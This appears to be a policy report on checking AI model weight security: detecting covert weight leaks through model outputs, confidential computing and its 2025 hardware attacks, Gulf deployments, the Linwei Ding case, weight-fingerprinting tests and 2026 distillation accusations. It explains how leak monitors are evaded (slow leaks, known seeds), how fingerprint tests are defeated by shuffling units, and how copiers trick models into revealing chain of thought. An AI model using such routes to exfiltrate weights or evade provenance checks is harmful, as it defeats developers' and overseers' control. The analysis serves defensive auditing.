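| Model | Caught, attacker without seeds | Caught, attacker with seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 0 to 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100% | 0 to 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 5.6 to 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 0% |

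When the attacker did not know the seeds, the alarm typically went off after 6 to 14 answers. No honest sequence triggered it in the tests. An auditor should ask who can learn the seeds, because the method's success depends heavily on keeping them secret.

The leaks that went undetected were slow. The fastest leak that the method nearly always missed carried just under 0.05 bits per token. If a token takes up about four bytes, a provider sending 1,000 gigabytes of text a day sends about 250 billion tokens, and a terabyte would take almost two years to leak at that rate. The model might be worth little by then, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that small secrets, such as passwords, could still get out.

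They also tested the earlier paper's way of classifying tokens, which missed every attack in the easier test and raised alarms on nearly all the honest sequences. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues had not said how to combine results over time, and the later team chose to raise an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. Still, it shows that a provider can't just install the 2025 version as published and rely on its alarms.

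These models are all much smaller than the leading ones; the largest has about 32 billion parameters. A provider would also have to remeasure the honest rate for each model and after each change to its software. Larger trials may follow. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its safety roadmap that it had built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. It also began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic gave no detection rate, and its employee Keri Warr is an author of both papers, so someone with no connection to the company still needs to test the method.

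### Running weights in someone else's building

A developer that runs its model in a foreign data centre has to put the weights on machines that another company owns. Ordinary encryption protects them in transit and on disk. But the chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, and the machine's owner could then read them from memory.

Confidential computing tries to close this gap. The chip sets aside a protected area, which engineers call a trusted execution environment, and the hardware stops the machine's owner and its other software from reading what is inside. A developer could use it like this:

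1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends them abroad and keeps the key at home.
2. The foreign machine sends an attestation showing that the chip is genuine, that the protection is on, and exactly which software is loaded.
3. The developer compares this with a list of approved software. If everything matches, it sends the key in a form that only the protected area can open.
4. The machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area and answers customers' questions.
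5. The developer asks for a new attestation at regular intervals and withholds the key at the next restart if anything has changed.

The auditor needs the record of attestations and the list of approved software. She also has to read that software or trust someone who has, because an approved program that leaks the weights would still produce a valid attestation. The model's answers still leave the building, so confidential computing does not replace the output check.

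The same feature could let auditors test a model without direct access to its weights, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. This would make audits less dangerous for the developer, since fewer people would hold copies that they could lose.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but in mid-2024 they thought it was not ready for everyday use. Protecting weights from an attacker who can touch the machine is harder. O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. Baker and colleagues want chip designs that outsiders can inspect and a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design.

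In October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that defeated the protections of Intel or AMD processors. Each attack required physical access to a server and a cheap device attached to its memory. TEE.fail recovered the secret keys that sign attestations, which someone could use to make an unprotected machine look protected. The researchers showed that this also undermined the checks on Nvidia's AI chips. A developer that relied on a forged attestation would send its own key to the thief.

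Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia said that physical controls reduce the risk. A large American cloud company has little reason to attack its customers and a lot to lose if it does. These answers are therefore reasonable for a bank that rents computers from one, but they offer little reassurance to a developer worried about the government of the country where the servers are.

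### American models in the Gulf

The Gulf states are the main test of these checks. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using its chips in the United Arab Emirates to provide models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own. The same month, the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

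The best-known assurances come from an agreement that Microsoft and G42 announced in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. G42 promised to follow American rules on security and exports. Reuters reported the following month that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on Emirati courts. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters that it was not yet possible to encrypt weights in use. He said Microsoft had considered a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre with tighter physical access.

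Smith's vault addresses the right problem, because the attacks of 2025 all required physical access to the machine. The financial penalties are less convincing, because Microsoft would first have to prove that G42 had broken its promises, and no payment would bring the weights back. The threat of penalties may still make G42 more careful about its staff and customers.

Under these arrangements, Microsoft monitors its partner, G42, and BIS monitors the companies with licences. Microsoft has invested in G42 and earns money from the region, so it has reasons to accept a weak explanation from it. BIS has no commercial stake, but it has few officers abroad and generally needs the host government's consent to enter a building.

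Neither could easily stop the host government. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power in domestic operations. Such a service can order a guard to open a door or an engineer to cooperate. There is no public evidence that the UAE or Saudi Arabia has done this to an American developer, but an auditor has to consider whether they could, and at present they probably could.

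She could still check several things that would make it harder:

- The developer keeps the keys outside the country and can refuse to send them.
- Guards who do not answer to the host government control the room with the servers.
- Seals on the servers show whether anyone has opened them, and inspectors can examine them without notice.
- A trusted server in another country checks a sample of the answers.

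The last item needs the questions as well as the answers, so the host country's privacy laws may limit it. A Gulf government that uses the model for its own work may refuse to let an American company replay its questions abroad.

A developer could avoid most of these difficulties by keeping its weights outside the Gulf and serving customers there over the network. Frankfurt is about 4,800 km from Dubai, so a signal would take at least 48 milliseconds to go there and back, which a chatbot user would hardly notice. But Gulf governments have paid for large data centres and want to run leading models in them. A compromise would be to run older models, whose theft would do less damage, in the Gulf and serve the newest ones from abroad.

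### What a successful audit proves

Testing a site's current security doesn't show whether the weights were stolen earlier. Suppose an employee copies a model's weights in February, and the developer then restricts access to 20 people, sets a strict limit on outgoing data and starts checking samples of the model's answers. If an auditor arrives in June and fails for two weeks to get a dummy file out, she can correctly report that the site resists theft, even though the employee already has the weights.

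An auditor can check the logs for signs that someone copied the weights earlier, but only as far back as the logs go. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone finds them. If the developer deletes its access logs after 12 months, an older theft may have left no trace. A careful auditor would therefore ask for logs that start on the day the developer created the weights, and report which weeks or systems they leave out.

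The auditor's findings should also be dated, because a new cloud partner or a software change can make them out of date within a week. The best time for an audit is before training begins, when there are no weights to steal. If a model has been running for a year, its weights may already have been stolen, so an audit is more useful for judging how secure the next model will be.

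## Establishing that weights were stolen

Stealing weights leaves the original file intact, so an investigator has to look for traces of the copying in the developer's logs, its network records and the behaviour of its staff. The records may show that a copy left the developer's network and whose account sent it, but not where it is now. If a suspiciously similar model later appears abroad, comparing it with the original may identify who has a copy, without showing how they got it.

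### Traces at the developer

A server reads the whole weight file every time it starts the model, so a complete read isn't suspicious in itself. Suppose a developer's servers start the model 200 times a day. The access log should then show 200 complete reads, and the investigator is looking for a 201st that doesn't match a scheduled start. She can find it by comparing the access log with the record of which jobs ran on which machines. A read from an engineer's account at three in the morning, with no matching job, is a good reason to interview the engineer, although a forgotten backup program could also have caused it. If the thief copied the weights from a server's memory after a normal start, the two records will match and the comparison won't reveal the theft.

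Outgoing traffic is good evidence of a fast theft and poor evidence of a slow one. Suppose a provider sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day on average, and the daily total typically varies by about 50 gigabytes. A thief who sends a terabyte in one day adds 20 times the usual variation. If he spreads it over 100 days, he adds only 10 gigabytes a day. Over the whole period, the usual variation in the total is:

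50 × √100 = 500 gigabytes

The stolen terabyte is twice that. An analyst might notice it if the business were otherwise steady, but traffic from a few new customers could easily hide it. Totals for each destination are more useful, because ten gigabytes a day to an address that no customer uses should stand out however busy the network is. Encryption changes the file's digital fingerprint, so the analyst can't search old traffic for the original fingerprint, but it leaves the file's size almost the same.

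Staff conduct can connect these records to a person. An investigator would look for undisclosed jobs, unexplained travel, and logins or door records that don't match where the employee was.

### Linwei Ding and Google's files

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, provides an example of evidence against an insider. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that, according to prosecutors, he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving the company, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

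Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files. A later indictment alleged more than 1,000, and the evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The Justice Department's description of the material covers:

- Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and the systems built around them
- its systems based on graphics processors
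- the software that lets chips communicate and carry out tasks
- the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training and running AI models
- a custom networking component called SmartNIC

The list does not include model weights. Ding took information about the machines that train Google's models, which could help a rival build a similar data centre but would not give it a finished model.

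Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a young Chinese company, Rongshu, offered him the job of chief technology officer, and that he took part in its investor meetings. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and circulated a document about replicating and upgrading Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither company. While he was promoting Zhisuan in China, he allegedly had an intern use his Google badge so he would seem to be at work. Comparing the badge records with his travel would have shown that the badge was used at Google while he was in China.

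A limit on outgoing data would not have stopped him. At 100 kilobytes a page, a high estimate, 2,000 pages total 200 megabytes, which takes less than three minutes to send at 10 Mbit/s. A one-terabyte model is 5,000 times larger. He also sent the files to Google's own cloud service, so a search for traffic to unfamiliar foreign addresses would probably have missed them.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He let the trade-secret counts stand. The ruling concerned what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding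 had applied to a Chinese government talent programme, but Mint places that application later in 2023.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. He must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that in October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him.

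The case shows how hard it can be to prove that a state was behind a theft. Prosecutors had the files, records of the uploads, evidence about the Chinese companies and the suspect himself, but they still could not prove that he meant to help the Chinese government. An investigator with only a network log and a foreign IP address will usually have much less to go on.

### Representative Khanna's letters

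On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* reports that Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get illegal access to the companies' model weights, and asked how the companies protect against such theft. Khanna warned that China could eliminate the American lead in AI by stealing the weights of one advanced model.

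Alper notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training on their models' answers, but that few cases of stolen weights are known. The five companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and none appears to have published a reply to Khanna. As a member of the minority party, he could not compel them to answer.

Full replies would still be hard to interpret, because a company can report only the attempts it noticed. If one company reported 40 attempts and a similar one reported none, the second might be safer or might have worse monitoring. Khanna would need to know what each company records and how long it keeps the records. The most useful figure might be the number of incidents in which a company could not tell whether its weights had been taken.

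### Comparing two sets of weights

An investigator who can get the suspect model's weights has much better evidence. A new model's weights start as random numbers, and training changes them but leaves traces of their starting values. Two developers who start separately will have different traces even if they use the same design and data.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) presents a statistical test of whether two models were trained from separate random starts. The test gives a p-value, which is how often two models with separate starts would match at least as closely as the two in question. A very small p-value means that separate starts are a very poor explanation for the match.

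The test relies on the order of the model's hidden units, which are small computing elements arranged in layers of thousands. Their order is arbitrary, so swapping unit 7 with unit 4,000, along with all their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. If unit 7 in the suspect model most resembles unit 7 in the victim's, unit 8 most resembles unit 8, and so on through the layer, the two models almost certainly share a starting point. Even with only ten units, the chance of independent models matching in perfect order is 1 in 3,628,800.

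For each layer, the examiner does the following:

1. She measures how similar the weights of each unit in one model are to those of every unit in the other.
2. She pairs the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. She calculates how well the pairing preserves the original order.
4. She converts the result into a p-value and combines it with the p-values from the other layers.

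The test statistic in the third step is Spearman's rank correlation, where *d* is the difference between the positions of two paired units and *h* is the number of units:

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*h* × (*h*² − 1))

Suppose a layer has five units, and units 1, 2 and 3 pair with their counterparts while 4 and 5 are swapped. The sum of *d*² is 2, so r = 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. Independent models give values around zero. Real layers have many more units, so even a slight tendency towards the original order is strong evidence against independence. With 10,000 units, independent models would reach a correlation of 0.05 only about three times in ten million.

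Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 published models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B, which form 69 related pairs and 141 independent ones. All 69 related pairs had p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest positive number the computer could store. The p-values for Llama 2 against four independent models were between 0.16 and 0.60.

The examiner sets the test's false-alarm rate by choosing how small a p-value to require. If she requires one below 0.01, she will wrongly accuse about one independent model in 100. This rate holds if one of the two developers used a training method that treats all hidden units alike, as the usual methods do, however the other developer trained its model. A victim who trained its own model this way can therefore rely on the test without trusting the suspect.

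### Further training, pruning and disguise

A thief would probably change a stolen model before using it. The most common change is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. The test still worked on Llemma, a model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Meta originally used.

Zhu and colleagues also compared Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, with the largest Llama 2 model and again got a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. The match shows that an examiner can trace a leaked file to the model it was derived from. It isn't evidence that Mistral stole anything, because Meta had published Llama 2.

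However, a thief can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning the model, which removes their original order without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test. In many language models, each hidden unit has weights in two tables, and the thief apparently has to shuffle both in the same way or the model will stop working properly. The examiner pairs the two models' units using the signals from one table, pairs them again using the other, and checks whether the two pairings agree. They should agree for a copy, however thoroughly the thief has shuffled it, but not for an independent model.

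The tougher test also works on models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning (removing parts of) a larger model. The test identified which layers Meta had kept, even though the smaller model had 8,192 hidden units per layer instead of 14,336. It also worked when Zhu and colleagues replaced any one of the 32 sets of hidden units in a Llama 2 derivative with a new set that was twice as wide and trained from scratch to do the same job.

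That is a reasonable imitation of a determined thief, but a state could retrain many layers at once, or might find a disguise that nobody has tested. Each retrained layer takes computing power, though, which reduces the benefit of stealing the model.

The tougher test, unlike the simpler one, has no mathematically guaranteed false-alarm rate. Its results for the 141 independent pairs were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be, and its results for every related pair were almost zero. This is encouraging, but 141 pairs can't establish a rate of one in a million. Even if none of them produced a false alarm, the true rate could still be about 2 per cent.

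Zhu and colleagues also trained two models with the same design and data but different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. At four stages of training, the tougher test gave p-values of 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027. An examiner who treated any value below 0.05 as a match would have wrongly called the models related at the last stage. One result that low among four isn't surprising for a sound test, but it is a good reason to require a much smaller p-value before accusing anyone.

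### High scores between unrelated models

Many other methods give a similarity score instead of a p-value, and a high score can be weak evidence that two models are related. CKA, a common method, compares how two models respond internally to the same inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) points out that CKA can reach 0.976 for unrelated models if the examiner uses 200 inputs and records 8,192 numbers for each. REEF, an earlier fingerprinting method, used 200 inputs.

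The reason is mathematical. For purely random numbers, the score is roughly:

numbers recorded per input ÷ (numbers recorded per input + inputs) = 8,192 ÷ 8,392 = 0.976

With 20,000 inputs, the score for the same random numbers would be about 0.29. A corrected version of CKA removes most of this error, but an expert witness who didn't know about the error could badly mislead a court.

*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates a fingerprint from the weights alone and compares fingerprints using centered kernel alignment (CKA). Its experiments include fine-tuned versions of Qwen, Mistral and Llama, a Qwen model with half its weights pruned, copies compressed to four or eight bits per weight, and unrelated models as controls. If the fingerprint is a single list of numbers, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation,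 so correlations of 0.9 and −0.9 both score 0.81. An examiner should therefore also check whether the correlation is positive.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

A 2025 dispute began with an accusation based on a similarity score that had no reliable false-alarm rate. Huawei published a model called Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that Huawei had built the model from Qwen-2.5 14B, a smaller model that Alibaba had already published.

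In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) studied the attention weights, which help a model relate the words in a text to one another. Each layer has four tables of these weights. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each table, which measures how widely its weights vary. This gave four curves for each model, showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. They then measured how closely Pangu's curves followed Qwen's.

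The four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had used "upcycling", in which a developer copies parts of an ordinary model into several specialised sub-networks and trains the result further. As a check, they looked at a Qwen model that Alibaba was known to have upcycled, and its curves stayed close to those of its parent.

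Another clue is that Huawei's published code still contained a copyright notice naming the Qwen team at Alibaba, according to zhangxinyue (2025).

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. It said that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that Huawei had made important innovations in its design (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab also said it had followed the relevant standards when referencing other open-source code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The paper later disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, though The Decoder found a copy in a web archive.

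Huawei's explanation could account for the copyright notice, since developers often keep the notices in open-source code they reuse. They can reuse code without using anyone's weights. Huawei's explanation doesn't account for the correlation, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

One problem is that smooth curves can easily match by chance. Suppose the spread in five successive layers is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in one model and 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 in another. The correlation is 0.98, although the curves have little in common except that both rise. Two developers with similar designs and training methods might well produce similar curves.

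The comparison group was also small, with only 12 models making 66 pairs, and some of the models were related. Within the Qwen family, correlations ran from 0.4 to 0.9. Yoon and colleagues attribute this range to natural variation among models from one developer, so 0.927 is only slightly above what a shared training method can produce. They also calculated ordinary p-values, but those test whether the true correlation is zero, and unrelated models often score 0.5. A more relevant test would measure how often unrelated models score above 0.9, but 66 pairs are too few to estimate that precisely.

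All four attention tables gave the accusation some support, and Yoon and colleagues found a similar match in another part of the two models. I think this was enough to justify a closer examination but well short of proof. Because both companies published their weights, anyone can repeat the calculation or apply the tougher test that Zhu and colleagues designed for models of different sizes. Nobody has to take HonestAGI's word for the numbers, so it matters little who was behind the group.

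Even a proven match would not have shown that Huawei stole secret weights, because anyone could download Qwen. The dispute was about whether Huawei had described its model honestly.

### Tests that see only the answers

If the suspect model's weights are unpublished, an outside investigator can only send it prompts and read its outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares these outputs with the original model's, using unrelated models to estimate how much similarity to expect by chance. In trials on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test identified 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models and was correct about 90 to 95 per cent of the models it flagged.

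That last figure depends on what share of the models were copies. If half were, and the test flagged 90 per cent of the copies, and 95 per cent of the models it flagged were copies, then it wrongly flagged about 4.7 per cent of the independent models. If only 2 per cent of the models were copies, just 28 per cent of those flagged by the same test would be copies.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a method that puts specially written prompts to the suspect. When the examiner could see only the answers, the results were:

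| Original model | Further-trained copies found | Compressed copies found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.4% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 88.3% | 96.9% | 0 to 0.6% |

The method also found 64 of 70 merged models, which combine the weights of Llama 3 8B with those of other models.

A thief can interfere with tests like these because he controls what the investigator sees. He could recognise the unusual prompts and refuse to answer them, or have another model reword every answer. *Stemma* (2026) needs detailed access to the original model but only the text of the suspect model's answers. It explicitly assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test, which is reasonable for a company that has carelessly ignored a licence but not for an intelligence service.

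Similar answers can also have causes other than stolen weights. A student model trained on another model's answers may sound like its teacher without containing any of its weights. A weight test treats the two models as independent, so it can distinguish stolen weights from copied answers, which the answers alone often can't do. Comparing outputs can also miss a real relationship between models. Zhu and colleagues compared models' probabilities for the next token and found that CodeLlama, which was derived from Llama 2, differed from it more than two independently trained models did.

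### A hypothetical case: from a match to a probability

Suppose an American developer finds unexplained reads of its weight file, and a foreign company later releases a similar model. Before testing the model, investigators think there is a 2 per cent chance that it is a copy. Their test catches 90 per cent of copies.

It helps to imagine 10,000 cases like this one. In 200 of them the model is a copy, and the test catches 180. In the other 9,800 it is independent, and the number of false accusations depends on the test's false-alarm rate:

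| False-alarm rate | Copies caught | Independent models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 180 | 9.8 | 95% |
| One in a million | 180 | 0.0098 | Over 99.9% |

With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, about one in three of the investigators' accusations would be wrong. Even if the test caught every copy, the share of correct accusations would rise only from 65 to 67 per cent.

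A very low false-alarm rate also makes it less important to agree on the initial estimate of the chance of theft. Suppose the foreign government puts that chance at only 0.1 per cent, not 2 per cent. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, a match would then mean an 8 per cent chance that the model is a copy, so the two governments would reach opposite conclusions. With a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the chance would still be about 99.9 per cent.

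Evidence from the developer's own records can make up for a weaker test. Suppose investigators find an unexplained transfer of a terabyte, which they consider ten times as likely if there was a theft as if there wasn't. This raises the chance of theft from 2 per cent to about 17 per cent, and a match on a test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate then raises it to about 95 per cent. The calculation works only if the transfer and the match are independent evidence. If the investigators found the transfer because the match led them to look for one, they should give it less weight, since a determined search through a large company's logs will nearly always turn up something odd.

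The one-in-a-million figure covers only coincidental matches. An examiner might also load the wrong file or receive a mislabelled one. If such mistakes produce a false match once in 1,000 cases, the real false-alarm rate is about 0.1 per cent, and the chance that the model is a copy falls to about 95 per cent. An independent laboratory should therefore repeat the test with files it obtained itself.

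If the test catches 90 per cent of copies, finding no match lowers the chance that the model is a copy from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. The test may catch far fewer if the thief knows how it works and has disguised the model.

### What a match leaves open

All these tests require access to a suspect model. A state that steals weights can run the model on an isolated network, only for its own analysts or hackers. It would give up the income from selling access, but it may care more about keeping the theft secret. Outsiders couldn't compare the weights or query the model, so proof would have to come from the developer's logs, a defector or a spy.

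To prove a match, the victim also has to let someone examine its own weights, which it has good reason to refuse if the examiner works for a rival state or might let them leak. The two sides could load both models onto an isolated machine that they have both inspected, and allow only the test result to leave. Alternatively, the victim could reveal a small part of its model, such as a single layer. Zhu and colleagues got extremely small p-values from single layers, and one layer out of 32 is only about 3 per cent of the model, so a thief would gain little from it.

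The victim must show that the weights are its own and that it had them first, because the test gives the same result no matter who copied whom. A developer can prepare for this by calculating a digital fingerprint of each layer after training a model, then publishing the list or leaving it with a notary. The fingerprints reveal nothing useful about the weights. In a later dispute, the developer can produce a layer and show that it matches a fingerprint recorded before the suspect model appeared.

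A match may also have a lawful explanation. Zhu and colleagues' test cannot distinguish a parent model and its child from two children of the same parent. If an American and a Chinese company each built a model on the same published version of Llama, the test would correctly find them related, although neither had taken anything from the other. The American company would need to show that it had trained its model from random weights, or that the match involved layers it had added itself.

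Even if the suspect model is known to have come from the victim's secret weights, the company using it may not have stolen them. It could have bought them from a criminal or from an employee of one of the developer's cloud partners. A developer could narrow the search by giving each data centre a copy with tiny, unique changes to the weights, so that a stolen copy could be traced to the site it came from. Further training might blur those marks, and they would identify only the site. To find the person responsible, the investigator would need the access logs, if the developer still had them.

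## Detecting the copying of a model through its answers

Distillation lets a rival copy much of what a model does by training another model on its answers. Google researchers developed the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate. Developers of language models now commonly use it to create training data. A company copying a rival's model might work like this:

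1. It chooses a skill, such as repairing faulty code, and writes many tasks that require it.
2. It sends the tasks to the teacher model through customer accounts and saves the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own student model to produce the answers that are left.

The Straits Times describes a small case from a November 2024 paper. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples.

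Copiers particularly want the teacher's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that these steps can contain information that the final answer leaves out. Customers normally see only a summary of the steps, so copiers try to trick the model into revealing them in full.

Comparing weights would not expose the student model, because its weights come from its own training. The copier queries the teacher model as a customer and does not need to break into the developer's network, so most of the evidence is in the developer's account records. Those records can show who collected answers, but proof that someone trained a model on those answers is in the copier's own files.

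### A week on 757 chips

Distillation weakens chip controls because the teacher's owner does much of the expensive computing. In June 2026, Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer was 1,000 tokens long, that is 28.8 billion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives the computing needed to train a one-trillion-parameter student on all of them once:

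6 × 10¹² × 2.88 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ operations

At 40 per cent of full speed, 757 H100s, the most the US remote-access limit allows, could do this in about a week. But the student has to be a capable model already, and building that model takes far more computing.

Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' operations disagreed, also crediting better engineering, algorithms and data. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) provides some evidence that distillation matters. It cites an unnamed source who said that American safeguards against distillation were part of the reason Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its November release date for a model of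 about 3 trillion parameters.

### Lawful distillation and broken terms

Developers distil their own models all the time to make cheaper versions. Toner adds that researchers' use of other companies' models is largely seen as legitimate if they aren't trying to build a commercial competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems, but breaking a company's terms is not the same as breaking an export control, and Osmonbekov (2026) points out that existing controls don't cover unauthorised distillation.

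A verifier therefore has to establish how a company got the answers and what it did with them, because distillation alone does not prove wrongdoing. It is also awkward for American developers to complain, since artists, authors and media companies are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes.

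### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It gave these figures:

| Company | Exchanges | Main evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request data traced to particular researchers |
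| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request data matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, the infrastructure used, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Anthropic also wrote that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Some of these claims would be strong evidence if an outsider could confirm them, but Anthropic published only totals, descriptions and an approximation of one prompt, without the logs or a list of accounts. Even a confirmed match with a Moonshot manager would show only that he had used Claude, perhaps to help with his own programming.

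OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to the House select committee on China that month, according to Just Security. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). He wrote that the government had "information indicating" this, which readers had to take on trust. The State Department also raised the matter formally with Beijing, according to Risky Business.

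In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic alleged that Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to a news report carried by Euronext. In July the White House accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable, a leading Anthropic model, to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

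The most detailed official document is an advisory that the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued on 8 September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They listed the American models each had targeted, and alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024.

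Some of that detail is doubtful. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but the dates as written still don't fit. Their list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published, so Moonshot would not have needed a fraudulent account to use it.

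The advisory also shouldn't count as fully independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. Its account of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours matches what Anthropic published in February. The agencies may have checked this against their own intelligence, but readers cannot tell whether they did.

The agencies wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they presented this as an inference and offered no direct evidence of state direction. Chinese policy documents encourage distillation for industry, but according to Reuters they don't tell companies to distil American models.

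### China's reply

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander" (PC Gamer). After the September advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a widely used, neutral technique (eSecurity Planet). None of the six companies answered requests for comment (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Alibaba had not immediately responded to the June accusation either.

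Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they told US officials they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments. One of Reuters' sources said Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. The two governments might find it easier to agree on that boundary than on whether a particular developer had crossed it.

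### Why limits on each account miss the pattern

The Alibaba figures look enormous in total and ordinary for each account:

28,800,000 exchanges ÷ 25,000 accounts ≈ 1,150 per account

1,150 ÷ 45 days ≈ 26 a day

A programmer who works with Claude all day could easily send more than that. A limit of 100 exchanges a day would not affect an average account in the alleged campaign. A limit of 10 would force the operators to use 64,000 accounts to collect the same number of exchanges, but it would also cut off many paying customers. Some accounts may be much busier than the average. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot AI used "hundreds" of accounts for 3.4 million exchanges, which is at least 3,400 per account.

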